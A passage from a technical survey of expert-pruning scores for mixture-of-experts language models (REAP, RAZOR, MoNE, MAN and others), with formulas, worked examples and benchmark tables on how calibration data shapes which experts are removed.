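In the example, the limit is 0.4 × (5 + 4) = 3.6, and the actual error is 3. The promoted expert differs from token to token, so ‖f_i‖ is hard to know in advance. Lasby and colleagues therefore look for experts with a small g_j × ‖f_j‖. This product is the known part of the limit, and a small gate weight g_j also reduces the unknown part, g_j × ‖f_i‖. Pruning by frequency uses neither the gate weight nor the output norm, which amounts to assuming that all selected experts contribute equally.

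The last step is to average g_j × ‖f_j‖ over only the tokens that the router sends to expert j. Lasby and colleagues argue that an average over all tokens may mostly reflect how often the router selects an expert, which would put specialists at risk of being pruned. R in the table above is such a specialist.

The bound doesn't by itself require dividing by n. It limits the damage to any one token, but the damage to the whole sample also depends on how many tokens are affected. Suppose a fourth expert receives only 10 tokens and has a REAP score of 1. Its gate-weighted norms add up to 10 and those of P add up to 600, yet REAP would delete P first. Dividing by n gives a rarely used expert the same weight as a frequently used one. That is sensible if users will ask for things that the calibration data barely covers. But if the calibration data is a fair sample of future use, REAP can use memory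 for experts that hardly anyone will need.

### What the bound leaves out

A norm measures the size of an output but not its direction. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an example of three experts that have equal gate weights. The example omits the replacement expert that the router would promote, so deleting one expert leaves the average of the other two.

| Outputs of the three experts | Original average | Change if the first goes | Change if the second goes | Change if the third goes |
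|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

The norms are 8, 3 and 10 in both rows, so REAP would delete the second expert in both cases. Deleting it is the best choice in the second row but the worst in the first, where its output is furthest from the average and the other experts can't reproduce it.

Song and Zheng also give an exact formula for the damage to one token, which includes the promoted expert and the change in weights. If y is the layer's original output and g_i is now the promoted expert's weight before renormalization,

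damage = ‖g_j × (f_j − y) − g_i × (f_i − y)‖ ÷ (1 − g_j + g_i).

In the earlier example, g_i before renormalization is 0.2, so the formula gives 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5, which is correct. Their score, RAZOR, is the root mean square of this damage over the tokens sent to the expert. With 25% or 50% of experts removed from two recent models, RAZOR's average over nine tasks was 0.02 to 0.06 higher than REAP's on a scale from 0 to 1.

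That gain is larger than one might expect from Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that including rerouting barely changes which experts rank lowest. RAZOR also differs from REAP in other ways, such as using a root mean square, which gives more weight to occasional large errors than a plain average does. A more exact formula did not always produce a more faithful model. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accounting for the remaining experts' new weights moved the pruned model's predictions further from the original's, by 7% when 25% of experts were removed and by 12% when 50% were.

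One reason is that even an exact formula for deleting a single expert assumes that the others remain, while pruning removes many. When half of a layer's experts are removed, the expert that the formula assumes will replace a deleted one may be removed too. REAP and RAZOR both score each expert alone, and *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of the whole family of scores.

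The inequality can fail in some models. Song and Zheng note that a router may add a correction when selecting experts but omit it when computing gate weights. A promoted expert could then receive a larger weight than the one it replaces.

### Results with half of the experts removed

Lasby and colleagues tested seven models with between 21 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They removed 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer and did not retrain the models. For models of up to 110 billion parameters, they measured the scores on about 2 million tokens of text from the domain they would test, such as programming exercises for coding. For the two largest models, they used longer texts and added examples of tool use and software repair.

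The coding score below is the average of the scores on EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks that run the model's programs against test cases. All figures are for models with 50% of their experts removed.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 22 | 0.523 | 0.348 | 0.364 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31 | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
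| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 0.296 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.165 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 107 | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 108 | 0.522 | 0.449 | 0.441 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,026 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

REAP came first on all seven. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-Coder-480B kept 97% of its coding score under REAP and 91% under EAN, but under Frequency it could no longer write working programs. Frequency badly damaged Kimi-K2 after removing only a quarter of its experts, and the model's score fell to 0.284. Size may not be the cause, because the two largest models also had different calibration data and stored their weights at lower precision.

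The same damage looks milder on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 0.750 on them before pruning and 0.506 after Frequency pruning removed half its experts, while guessing would score roughly 0.34. A model only has to assign the highest probability to one of several given answers, whereas writing a program takes hundreds of tokens in a row, and each mistake becomes part of the input for the next token.

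These results are stronger evidence for measuring outputs than for protecting specialists. EAN still includes frequency, but switching from Frequency to EAN raised the 480-billion-parameter model's result from 0.010 to 0.580. Switching to REAP added another 0.039, but REAP makes two changes to EAN: it divides by n and multiplies by the gate weight. Song and Zheng's experiments help separate these changes, because the score they call EAN is an average over the routed tokens (Liu and colleagues call this version MAN) and differs from REAP only in lacking the gate weight. The two scores finished within 0.005 of each other in three of their four comparisons, and REAP led by 0.033 in the fourth, so the gate weight seems to add little in most cases. The effect of dividing by n is harder to determine because neither study changes that alone.

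Removing half the experts lowers some scores even under REAP. Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer, lost 44% of its coding score. Kimi-K2 kept its coding ability, but its score on multi-turn tool-use tasks fell from 0.355 to 0.164. When pruning was calibrated on programming data, Qwen3-30B's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.721 to 0.503, so a coding score can fail to reflect a large loss of general knowledge.

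Pruning is also not always the best way to save memory. When Lasby and colleagues stored Qwen3-30B's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the model shrank to a quarter of its original size and scored 0.805 on EvalPlus. Removing half the experts at full precision only halved the size and gave a lower score, 0.780. Pruning became useful when the model had to be even smaller. At an eighth of the original size, 4-bit storage combined with REAP scored 0.776, while 2-bit storage scored 0.286.

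### Where the simpler scores kept up

The three pruning scores gave much closer results when 25% of the experts were removed. On Qwen3-30B, the coding averages were 0.553 for Frequency, 0.554 for EAN and 0.551 for REAP, against 0.558 for the unpruned model. Those gaps are no larger than the variation between calibration samples. On Llama-4-Scout, REAP had the lowest average of the three, at 0.473 against 0.508 for Frequency and 0.517 for EAN, mainly because of a low result on LiveCodeBench.

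Even at 50% removal, Frequency and EAN scored higher than REAP on some tasks. On mathematics, Qwen3-30B averaged 0.865 when pruned by Frequency, 0.864 by EAN and 0.857 by REAP. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 0.536 under EAN and 0.522 under REAP, both close to its unpruned score of 0.540. EAN also scored slightly higher than REAP on Kimi-K2's tool-use tasks at both pruning levels.

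Most of these reversals are too small to establish that the other score is better. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a gap of 0.014 is seven tasks, and the mathematics result is based on a single calibration sample. The reversals do show that REAP's advantage over EAN is modest and depends on the task, whereas its advantage over Frequency at 50% is often very large.

Frequency's advantage in mathematics also did not hold under other conditions. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, removed half the experts from the same model and tested it on MATH-500, one of the two mathematics benchmarks that Lasby and colleagues had used. Frequency scored 0.663, compared with 0.860 in the earlier study, and REAP scored 0.947, compared with 0.838. Lasby and colleagues had switched off the model's step-by-step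 reasoning. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated on complete reasoning traces, and their unpruned model scored 0.964 instead of 0.872. Longer answers give a pruned model more chances to go wrong, which may explain why Frequency scored so much lower in the second study. The calibration problems also differed, so answer length is only a likely explanation.

### An earlier comparison of sixteen criteria

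EAN had done best in the broadest test of such scores before REAP. Jaiswal and colleagues compared 16 criteria on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B. Some criteria used only expert or router weights, while others used routing behavior (including usage frequency), the experts' outputs, or gradients. For each criterion, they tried deleting the lowest-scoring experts and, separately, the highest-scoring ones.

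In each round of pruning, they removed one expert from every layer, trained the remaining network briefly on ordinary text, and recomputed the scores. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Pruning half the experts by EAN raised the instruction-following model's perplexity from 7.82 to 9.99. Random pruning raised it to 13.71, and the next best criterion, which compares the tokens that different experts receive, raised it to 10.43. EAN gave the lowest perplexity of the leading criteria at every pruning level from 25% to 75%. Jaiswal and colleagues report that EAN and the best gradient measure outperformed usage frequency.

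Much of this success depended on updating the scores. When Jaiswal and colleagues used EAN to remove half of the basic model's experts in a single step, perplexity rose to 14.74, not far below the 17.08 from random removal. Recomputing EAN after each round of pruning reduced it to 10.44, and adding the brief training reduced it further to 9.76. As with Truong and Hasson's image classifiers, a ranking made on the intact network became outdated as pruning continued.

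The study therefore doesn't contradict the later results for REAP, which was not among the 16 criteria. Lasby and colleagues pruned experts in a single step, mostly from models with far more experts per layer, and judged the models by the text they generated. They warn that perplexity can be a poor guide to how well a compressed model generates text.

### When counting is enough

Frequency is easier to measure than EAN or REAP, an advantage that accuracy tables don't show. It requires only the router's choices, so a company could count uses while serving customers. EAN and REAP need the norm of every selected expert's output. Computing these norms adds little work to a calibration run, which has to compute the outputs anyway, but it requires changing the code that runs the experts.

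*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) tested several router statistics as weights in a pair of more elaborate pruning methods. Multiplying all the statistics together gave the best overall results, but the paper uses activation frequency by default because it is effective and simple.

Whether frequency alone is accurate enough depends on the model and the share of experts removed. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared the methods fairly by giving each one the same calibration data, drawn from the same domain as the test. The methods scored as follows on LiveCodeBench.

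| Model | Unpruned | Frequency, 25% removed | REAP, 25% removed | Frequency, 50% removed | REAP, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.667 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.455 | 0.617 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.653 | 0.322 | 0.642 | 0.032 | 0.499 |

Pruning a quarter of the experts by usage frequency worked as well as REAP on the two Qwen models but halved the score on GLM-4.5-Air. On Mixtral-8x7B, removing the two least-used experts in each layer gave a lower mathematics score than removing two at random (0.090 against 0.202). Scores can also drop abruptly as more experts are removed. Qwen3-235B scored 0.932 on MATH-500 with half its experts pruned by frequency. With 62.5% pruned, it scored 0.003 using frequency and 0.936 using REAP. An engineer who prunes by frequency therefore has to test the model at the exact level of removal, because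 good results at one level may not hold at the next.

Pruning by frequency may also damage knowledge of uncommon subjects more than common skills. When Song and Zheng used it to remove a quarter of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on competition mathematics fell only from 0.763 to 0.750. On SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate-level disciplines, it fell from 0.628 to 0.514. REAP lost about half as much on SuperGPQA, scoring 0.570. One would expect this if some rarely used experts hold specialized knowledge, although Song and Zheng didn't trace the lost answers to particular experts.

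If a model is meant for one narrow task, counting how often each expert is used on that task can refine a more general score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes preparing a model for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The procedure started from a published REAP version of the model with 288 experts per layer. In each layer, it replaced up to 16 experts that were almost never used on the puzzles with experts that were used more and that a larger REAP version had kept, for a total of 753 replacements. The procedure counted use within small groups of inputs so that it could detect specialists. It kept an expert with low overall use if that expert did a large share of the work for any single puzzle or any one stage of a long answer.

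## Sorting experts by frequency and output variance in MoNE

REAP gives a high score to an expert with large outputs. But if those outputs are nearly the same for every token, the model could store one typical output and reuse it instead of keeping the whole expert in memory. *MoNE* (Mixture-of-Novices-and-Experts; Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by replacing each pruned expert with a constant vector, called a novice. It chooses which experts to replace based on how often the router selects each one and how much its output varies from token to token.

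### Comparing the two measures

Zhang and colleagues show both measures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model, in two heat maps, one for frequency and one for variance. In each map, rows are layers, columns are experts, and color shows the value. Readers can compare an expert's values across the two maps, which sorts the experts into four groups.

| | Output varies widely | Output is stable |
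|---|---|---|
| Often selected | Keep, since a constant would be wrong for many tokens | A constant may be enough, despite the heavy use |
| Rarely selected | Possible specialist | First candidate for replacement |

Zhang and colleagues circle examples of every group except the last. The same experts stand out on different tasks, both in this model and in two others, which is evidence that the highest-ranking experts stay the same across tasks. Pruning depends on the lowest-ranking experts, and the circles don't show whether those also stay the same.

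### The score

With n, f and g as in the REAP formula, let f̄ be the average of an expert's n outputs. The first part of the score measures variation:

spread = ‖√(sum of (f − f̄)² ÷ (n − 1))‖

The squares and the square root apply to each coordinate of the output separately, which gives one standard deviation per coordinate. The norm then combines them into a single number. The second part is the average gate weight:

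mean gate weight = (sum of g over the n tokens) ÷ n

The two parts are multiplied together:

MoNE score = spread × mean gate weight

The method replaces the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

The published score combines variance with gate weight. Zhang and colleagues call the second part "frequency-based" and describe the method as pruning experts with low usage, but dividing by n removes the usage frequency, as it does in REAP. Usage frequency can therefore affect the score only indirectly.

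### Large outputs that a constant can replace

Low variance and low impact are different kinds of evidence about an expert's importance. In a hypothetical example, two experts each output a single number, so the spread of each expert's outputs is an ordinary standard deviation. Each expert receives three tokens, all with a gate weight of 0.3.

| Expert | Outputs | Mean output | Spread | MoNE score | REAP score |
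|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| V | −3, 0, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

REAP would delete V because its outputs are small. MoNE would replace S, even though S adds much more to the layer's output. Setting S to zero would change that output by 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 on the three tokens, while replacing S with the constant 10 would change it by only 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The best constant for V is zero, so replacing V with a novice would be no better than setting its output to zero.

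For any expert, the average squared size of the output equals the squared size of the mean output plus the average squared distance from that mean. This is 100 + 0.67 for S and 0 + 6 for V. Setting an expert to zero loses both terms, whereas replacing it with its mean output loses only the second. A low spread therefore doesn't show that an expert is unimportant, and it justifies removing the expert only if the mean output replaces it.

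### What the novice does

The novice is f̄, the average output over the calibration tokens that the router sent to the expert. If those tokens are a random sample of the ones the expert would receive in future, f̄ is an unbiased estimate of the expert's mean output, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. It can still differ from the expert's output on every individual token, and a novice based on few tokens may be far from the true mean. The typical error in estimating that mean is the spread divided by the square root of n, so it is ten times larger with 4 tokens than with 400.

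The mean is also the constant that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Zhang and colleagues use unsquared distances in their objective, and the mean doesn't always minimize the sum of those. For example, if an expert outputs 0, 0 and 9, the total distance is 12 from the mean of 3 but 9 from a constant of 0.

Unlike in the usual kind of expert pruning, the router stays as it was. It can still select a removed expert, and the layer then multiplies the novice by the gate weight that the expert would have had. No other expert takes its place and no other gate weight changes, which avoids both of the errors that Lasby and colleagues analyzed for REAP. If a token loses one expert, the layer's output changes by

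damage = g × ‖f − f̄‖.

The MoNE score approximates the average of this damage over the tokens that the expert receives. Like REAP, it therefore estimates conditional impact, but for replacing an expert with a constant instead of deleting it. The replacement resembles mean ablation, except that the constant is used only when the router selects the expert, so other tokens are unaffected in that layer.

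A novice takes up almost no memory. Replacing half the experts of Qwen3-30B with novices reduced memory use from 62.7 to 32.7 gigabytes when the model processed one text at a time. Novices also save computation, because a token that reaches a novice skips the expert's calculations. With half the experts replaced, the model ran 10–11% faster on single texts and 31–36% faster on batches of 512. *Efficiently Editing Mixture-of-Experts Models with Compressed Experts* describes a related method that replaces the less important activated experts with small modules, mainly to save computation.

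### Results on five models

Zhang and colleagues removed 25% or 50% of the experts from the base versions of five models without retraining them. They calibrated on 100 samples of Zyda2, a collection of general training text. They compared MoNE with four other methods:

- Angular removes whole layers.
- FLAP removes channels inside the weight matrices. It scores them by how much their inputs fluctuate and compensates with average outputs, so it applies much the same idea to smaller components.
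- MC-SMoE merges experts.
- RS deletes the experts with the lowest routing scores.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on nine multiple-choice or yes/no tests, where guessing would score about 39. It leaves out Angular, which scored 7 to 26 points below MoNE.

| Model | Removed | Unpruned | FLAP | MC-SMoE | RS | MoNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (7 billion parameters) | 25% | 66.6 | 58.3 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
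| | 50% | 66.6 | 50.4 | 43.5 | 39.6 | 50.5 |
| Moonlight (16 billion) | 25% | 71.6 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| | 50% | 71.6 | 55.0 | 50.7 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion) | 25% | 67.2 | 63.5 | 59.4 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| | 50% | 67.2 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 73.8 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| | 50% | 73.8 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-57B | 25% | 71.9 | 71.8 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
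| | 50% | 71.9 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 40.0 | 66.6 |

MoNE came first in eight of the ten rows. FLAP matched it on Qwen2-57B at 25%, and RS beat it by 1.7 points on Qwen3-30B at 50%. MoNE differed most from RS in reliability. RS reduced two of the models to roughly the level of guessing, while MoNE never scored below 50. MoNE could remove between 16% (on OLMoE and Moonlight) and 25% (on Qwen2-57B) of the experts for a loss of about one point.

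Many of the gaps at 25% are too small to mean much. One experiment compared several versions of the score, including one that multiplies its two parts and one that adds their logarithms. These two rank experts in the same order, so they should remove the same experts, but Qwen3-30B scored 72.7 with the product and 73.7 with the logarithms. Something unrelated to the ranking, such as rounding or a difference between runs, must have caused this gap of about one point. MoNE's lead over RS on the same model was only 0.2 points.

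Another reason the RS results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite are uncertain is that Zhang and colleagues report identical scores on all nine tests for two different calibration datasets, which suggests a copying error. With larger samples of Zyda2, RS scored about 0.6 points higher than MoNE on this model at 25%, but MoNE still scored about 4 points higher at 50%.

The averages also hide large losses in academic knowledge. With half its experts replaced, Moonlight averaged 61.3 across the nine tests. Its score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 81.1 to 78.8. But its score on MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, fell from 67.3 to 23.6, no better than guessing among four answers. RS did equally badly on MMLU, while FLAP scored 36.8.

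### Which parts of the method help

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of MoNE that used only frequency or only variance, and versions that deleted experts without adding novices. They averaged the results over three models, two calibration datasets and three sample sizes. The full method generally did best, especially with half the experts removed. Its largest advantage over the reduced versions was 8.85 points, among tests that included PIQA. But on MMLU, ranking by frequency alone did slightly better.

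How frequency and variance were combined mattered most on OLMoE, the smallest model. Replacing their product with a weighted sum reduced its score from 61.0 to 57.1, whether variance made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the weight. The identical results suggest that one measure was numerically so much larger that the sum effectively ranked experts by it alone, whatever the weights. A product avoids this because changing the units of one measure multiplies every expert's score by the same factor. On Qwen2-57B, however, the weighted sums scored about 0.8 points higher than the product.

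The benefit of MoNE over RS nearly vanished after further training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the OLMoE models with 25% of experts removed on another 2 billion tokens, MoNE rose from 61.0 to 64.2 and RS rose from 50.1 to 64.1. Most of the damage from RS therefore took little training to repair, at least on these tests. One possible reason is that deleting experts shifts a layer's average output, and later layers can quickly adapt to this. A novice prevents much of the shift, so it is most useful when nobody plans to retrain the model.

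### Rarely used experts with variable outputs

A specialist may be selected rarely but produce outputs that vary widely across the tokens it receives. MoNE may or may not keep it, depending on how frequency is defined in the product. The next table compares two more invented experts on 1,000 calibration tokens.

| Expert | Tokens received | Mean gate weight | Spread | Published score | Published score × usage frequency |
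|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 500 | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| U | 5 | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 0.03 |

Under the published score, MoNE keeps U and replaces T. If the product included usage frequency, as the description of the method implies, it would estimate each expert's total contribution. MoNE would then replace U, because the router selects U a hundred times less often than T, while the spread of U's outputs is only twice as large.

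The published score can still remove a specialist. If U usually ranked last among the selected experts and had a mean gate weight of 0.05, its score would drop to 1, below that of T. The spread can also be too low by chance, since five tokens from the same document may produce similar outputs even if the expert's outputs vary widely across other documents. With only one token, the formula for the spread divides by zero, and with none, there is no average output to store. A program needs an extra rule for these cases, and treating the missing score as zero would remove the expert.

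The experts that MoNE replaced tended to be used less than average. On randomly generated inputs to Qwen3-30B, the novices that replaced them received 6–9% of tokens when they made up 25% of the experts, and 33–35% when they made up half. Experts with low gate weights or stable outputs may be selected less often, so the score can favor frequently used experts without counting uses.

After calibration on Zyda2, a general text dataset, pruning lowered the score of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 46.9 to 9.9. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on training problems from the same benchmark instead, the pruned model scored 48.5. So the method could find a set of experts that preserved this specialized ability, but it replaced some of the experts the model needed when it scored them on general text.

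## How calibration data changes the ranking of experts

MoNE's results on difficult mathematics depended heavily on the calibration data, and Lasby and colleagues saw a similar effect with programming. When they calibrated on C4 (a large collection of general web text) instead of programming exercises, coding accuracy collapsed, and several compressed models produced incoherent text and scored 0%. Liu and colleagues investigated which part of a score makes its ranking depend on the calibration data.

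### One formula for most of the scores

Liu and colleagues define a family of scores, in which n, g and f have the same meanings as in the REAP formula:

S(b, α, β) = (sum of g^α × ‖f‖^β over the n tokens) ÷ n^b

The exponent b is 0 or 1. When b is 0, the score is a total that grows every time the router selects the expert. When b is 1, the score is an average per use, so usage frequency does not affect it. The exponents α and β can be 0, 1 or 2 and control how much the gate weight and the output norm count. An exponent of 0 removes a quantity from the score, while an exponent of 2 gives extra weight to large values.

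| Score | b | α | β | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | Number of tokens |
| SEER | 0 | 1 | 0 | Total gate weight |
| EAN | 0 | 0 | 1 | Total output norm |
| RCN (routed contribution norm) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Total of gate weight × norm |
| RCE (routed contribution energy) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Total of (gate weight × norm)² |
| REAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | Average of gate weight × norm |
| MAN (mean activation norm) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Average norm |
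| MSAN (mean squared activation norm) | 1 | 0 | 2 | Average squared norm |

With all three exponents at 0, each token adds 1 to the sum, so the score is n, which is Frequency. Setting only b to 1 gives n ÷ n, which can't rank experts because it is 1 for all of them. RCN estimates an expert's total contribution, and REAP estimates its conditional impact. MAN is REAP without the gate weight. Unlike MAN, MSAN favors experts with occasional large outputs. For example, norms of 1 and 9 have the same average as two norms of 5, but their average square is 41 instead of 25. MoNE's score doesn't fit the family because it measures how much an expert's outputs vary.

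### Checking the shortcut behind the formula

None of these scores accounts for the rerouting that follows a deletion. If r is the part of the change in the layer's output that comes from rerouting, then

exact damage = sum of ‖g × f + r‖ over the n tokens,

proxy = sum of g × ‖f‖ over the n tokens.

In the earlier two-expert example for REAP, the proxy is 0.4 × 5 = 2, while the exact damage is 1.5.

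Computing the exact damage means blocking one expert, letting the router select again for every affected token, and repeating this for each expert in the layer. Liu and colleagues did this for four models on about 500,000 tokens of C4 and found that agreement between the two measures was mostly around 95% or more. Agreement was lowest for Qwen3-30B with a quarter of its experts removed, where roughly 27 of the 32 experts to delete in each layer were the same under both measures.

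The test supports using a proxy that takes little compute to estimate total damage. That proxy is the same as RCN, which keeps frequency in the score, so the test doesn't show that dividing by n is right. Liu and colleagues based their choice to divide by n on how rankings respond to a change of data.

### Why frequency ties a ranking to its sample

Liu and colleagues scored every expert on three calibration sets: C4, programming exercises and mathematics problems. They measured how many of the lowest-ranked experts the three rankings shared. Switching b from 0 to 1 raised the overlap substantially. Removing the gate weight and including the output norm each raised it further, though squaring the norm made little difference. MAN and MSAN had the highest overlap in the family.

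An invented example shows the reason. Two experts have equal gate weights, and their output norms are the same for prose and code.

| Expert | Output norm (MAN) | Tokens in prose sample | Tokens in code sample | EAN on prose | EAN on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 1,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 200 |
| K | 6 | 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 6,000 |

EAN deletes K when calibrated on prose and H when calibrated on code, while MAN deletes H in both cases. If the model will only process prose, deleting H is the wrong choice, because H contributes far more to prose than K does. MAN's consistency across samples therefore doesn't show that its ranking is accurate, since ranking experts by their position in the layer would also give the same result on any data.

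### Results for general use

Liu and colleagues tested the scores for a general-purpose model by calibrating on C4 and measuring performance on coding, writing, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B with a quarter of its experts removed. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and another language model graded the writing.

| Score | EvalPlus | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Writing | Multiple choice | Average |
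|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.871 | 0.368 | 0.923 | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.737 | 0.724 |
| Frequency | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.904 | 0.196 | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.411 |
| EAN | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.910 | 0.194 | 0.623 | 0.735 | 0.411 |
| REAP | 0.599 | 0.137 | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.600 | 0.721 | 0.619 |
| MAN | 0.868 | 0.346 | 0.937 | 0.792 | 0.570 | 0.727 | 0.707 |

EAN and MAN differ only in whether the score is divided by n, so comparing them isolates the effect of that division, which the original tests of REAP could not do. Dividing by n raised the average from 0.411 to 0.707, almost entirely by preserving performance on programming and harder mathematics. Frequency and EAN did better than MAN on writing, the task most like web text, because selecting experts by either measure kept the ones used for web text, while programming relies on others. Adding the gate weight to MAN, which gives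 REAP, lowered the average to 0.619, although Song and Zheng had found that the gate weight made little difference on other models.

The other three models showed much smaller gains. The better of MAN and MSAN beat the best older score by 1.3 points on OLMoE, 2.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 2.9 on ERNIE-4.5-21B. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only MSAN beat the older scores, and MAN did worse than EAN. Pruning by MAN, the best score on OLMoE, still badly damaged that model, lowering its average from 0.396 to 0.186 and leaving it with almost no coding ability.

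When Liu and colleagues recalibrated on programming exercises and repeated all the tests on Qwen3-30B, MAN again averaged 0.707, while REAP rose from 0.619 to 0.690. But with half the experts removed, MAN's results depended heavily on the calibration data. The model it pruned scored about 0.01 on EvalPlus when calibrated on C4. Switching to programming exercises raised that score to 0.850 and lowered the model's results in writing, mathematics and multiple choice by less than 0.02. For this model, programming exercises were a better basis for general-purpose pruning than general text.

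### Results for a known task

If the calibration data match the model's future work, usage frequency helps predict which experts that work will need. Liu and colleagues tested this by calibrating on programming exercises for the coding benchmarks and on mathematics problems for the mathematics benchmarks. The following are the EvalPlus scores with a quarter of the experts removed.

| Score | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | ERNIE-4.5-21B | Qwen3-30B |
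|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.341 | 0.549 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Frequency | 0.341 | 0.297 | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| EAN | 0.345 | 0.440 | 0.821 | 0.864 |
| RCN | 0.333 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.868 |
| REAP | 0.300 | 0.465 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| MAN | 0.243 | 0.444 | 0.830 | 0.871 |

Changing only the calibration data raised Frequency's score on Qwen3-30B from 0.000 to 0.862. On OLMoE, the order of the scores reversed, with Frequency matching the unpruned model's 0.341 and MAN falling to 0.243.

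Based on these results, Liu and colleagues recommend ranking experts for general use by their average output norm over the tokens they receive, leaving out the gate weight, as MAN and MSAN do. For a known task with matching calibration data, they recommend combining frequency, gate weight and output norm, as RCN and RCE do.

The evidence for the general-use half is stronger. RCN or RCE had the best average rank on matched data in only three of six combinations of model and pruning level. REAP came first on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, EAN on Qwen3-30B at 25%, and MAN, narrowly, on ERNIE-4.5-21B at 50%. OLMoE is the only model in the table where dividing EAN by n clearly hurt results. On the other three, MAN scored slightly higher than EAN and beat plain Frequency.

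Counting uses can fail badly even on well-matched data. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 experts per layer, using 25 worked examples from each domain they tested. With half the experts removed, the model averaged 31.6 over eight benchmarks when experts were ranked by Frequency, 56.5 when ranked by total gate weight, and 66.6 when ranked by their own score, EASY-EP. The unpruned model averaged 67.2. EASY-EP multiplies gate weight by output norm, as RCN does, and gives more weight to tokens whose direction the layer's experts change most. Its success fits the advice to use total contribution on matched data, and the failure of Frequency shows that the count can't replace the whole product.

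Finding the right experts took little data. On a programming benchmark, five examples were enough to identify over 90% of the 128 experts with the highest gate weights, and 25 were enough to identify 99%. Pruning one model for several domains was harder. When Dong and colleagues averaged each expert's scores across domains, EASY-EP's result fell from 66.6 to 61.5, mainly because the score on financial questions dropped from 78.8 to 58.0.

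### How far the domains differ

In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) counted how often the router selected each expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. They used 500,000 tokens of encyclopedia prose and 500,000 tokens of code, and listed the 64 experts in each layer that each kind of text used most. On average, the two lists shared 16.4% of their experts, compared with the 25% expected for random lists of that length. The experts used most on prose therefore tend not to be the ones used most on code.

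In the typical layer, the router selected every expert at least once, and no layer had more than one unused expert. Developers usually train routers with a penalty for uneven loads, which discourages idle experts. The safest kind of deletion, like removing a ReLU neuron that never activates, is therefore rarely possible in this model.

Chen and Yao also calculated how much of the router's activity on code would remain if each layer kept only 128 of its 256 experts. Keeping the 128 most used for code would preserve 81% of that activity, while keeping the 128 most used for prose would preserve only 38%. The two sets together contain 198 experts, so a model that kept both would lose less than a quarter of the total. Chen and Yao conclude that there is almost no room for a single general-purpose pruned model. But they ranked experts by frequency, the measure that depends most on domain, and they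 didn't prune the model and test it.

A ranking by impact also differs between domains. *KEEP* (Kleinegger and Alistarh, 2026) applied REAP's score to the same model with only three prompts per subject, so its percentages are rough. The half of the experts that scored highest on mathematics held 93% of the total score on mathematics, 82% on code and 53% on creative writing. A random half would hold about 50%. Language mattered less than subject. Experts chosen on general-knowledge questions in English held 83–86% of the total score on such questions in German, Chinese and French.

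To test whether such differences affect answers, Dong and colleagues removed the experts in DeepSeek-R1 that ranked in the top half by gate weight for one domain but not for the other two.

| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
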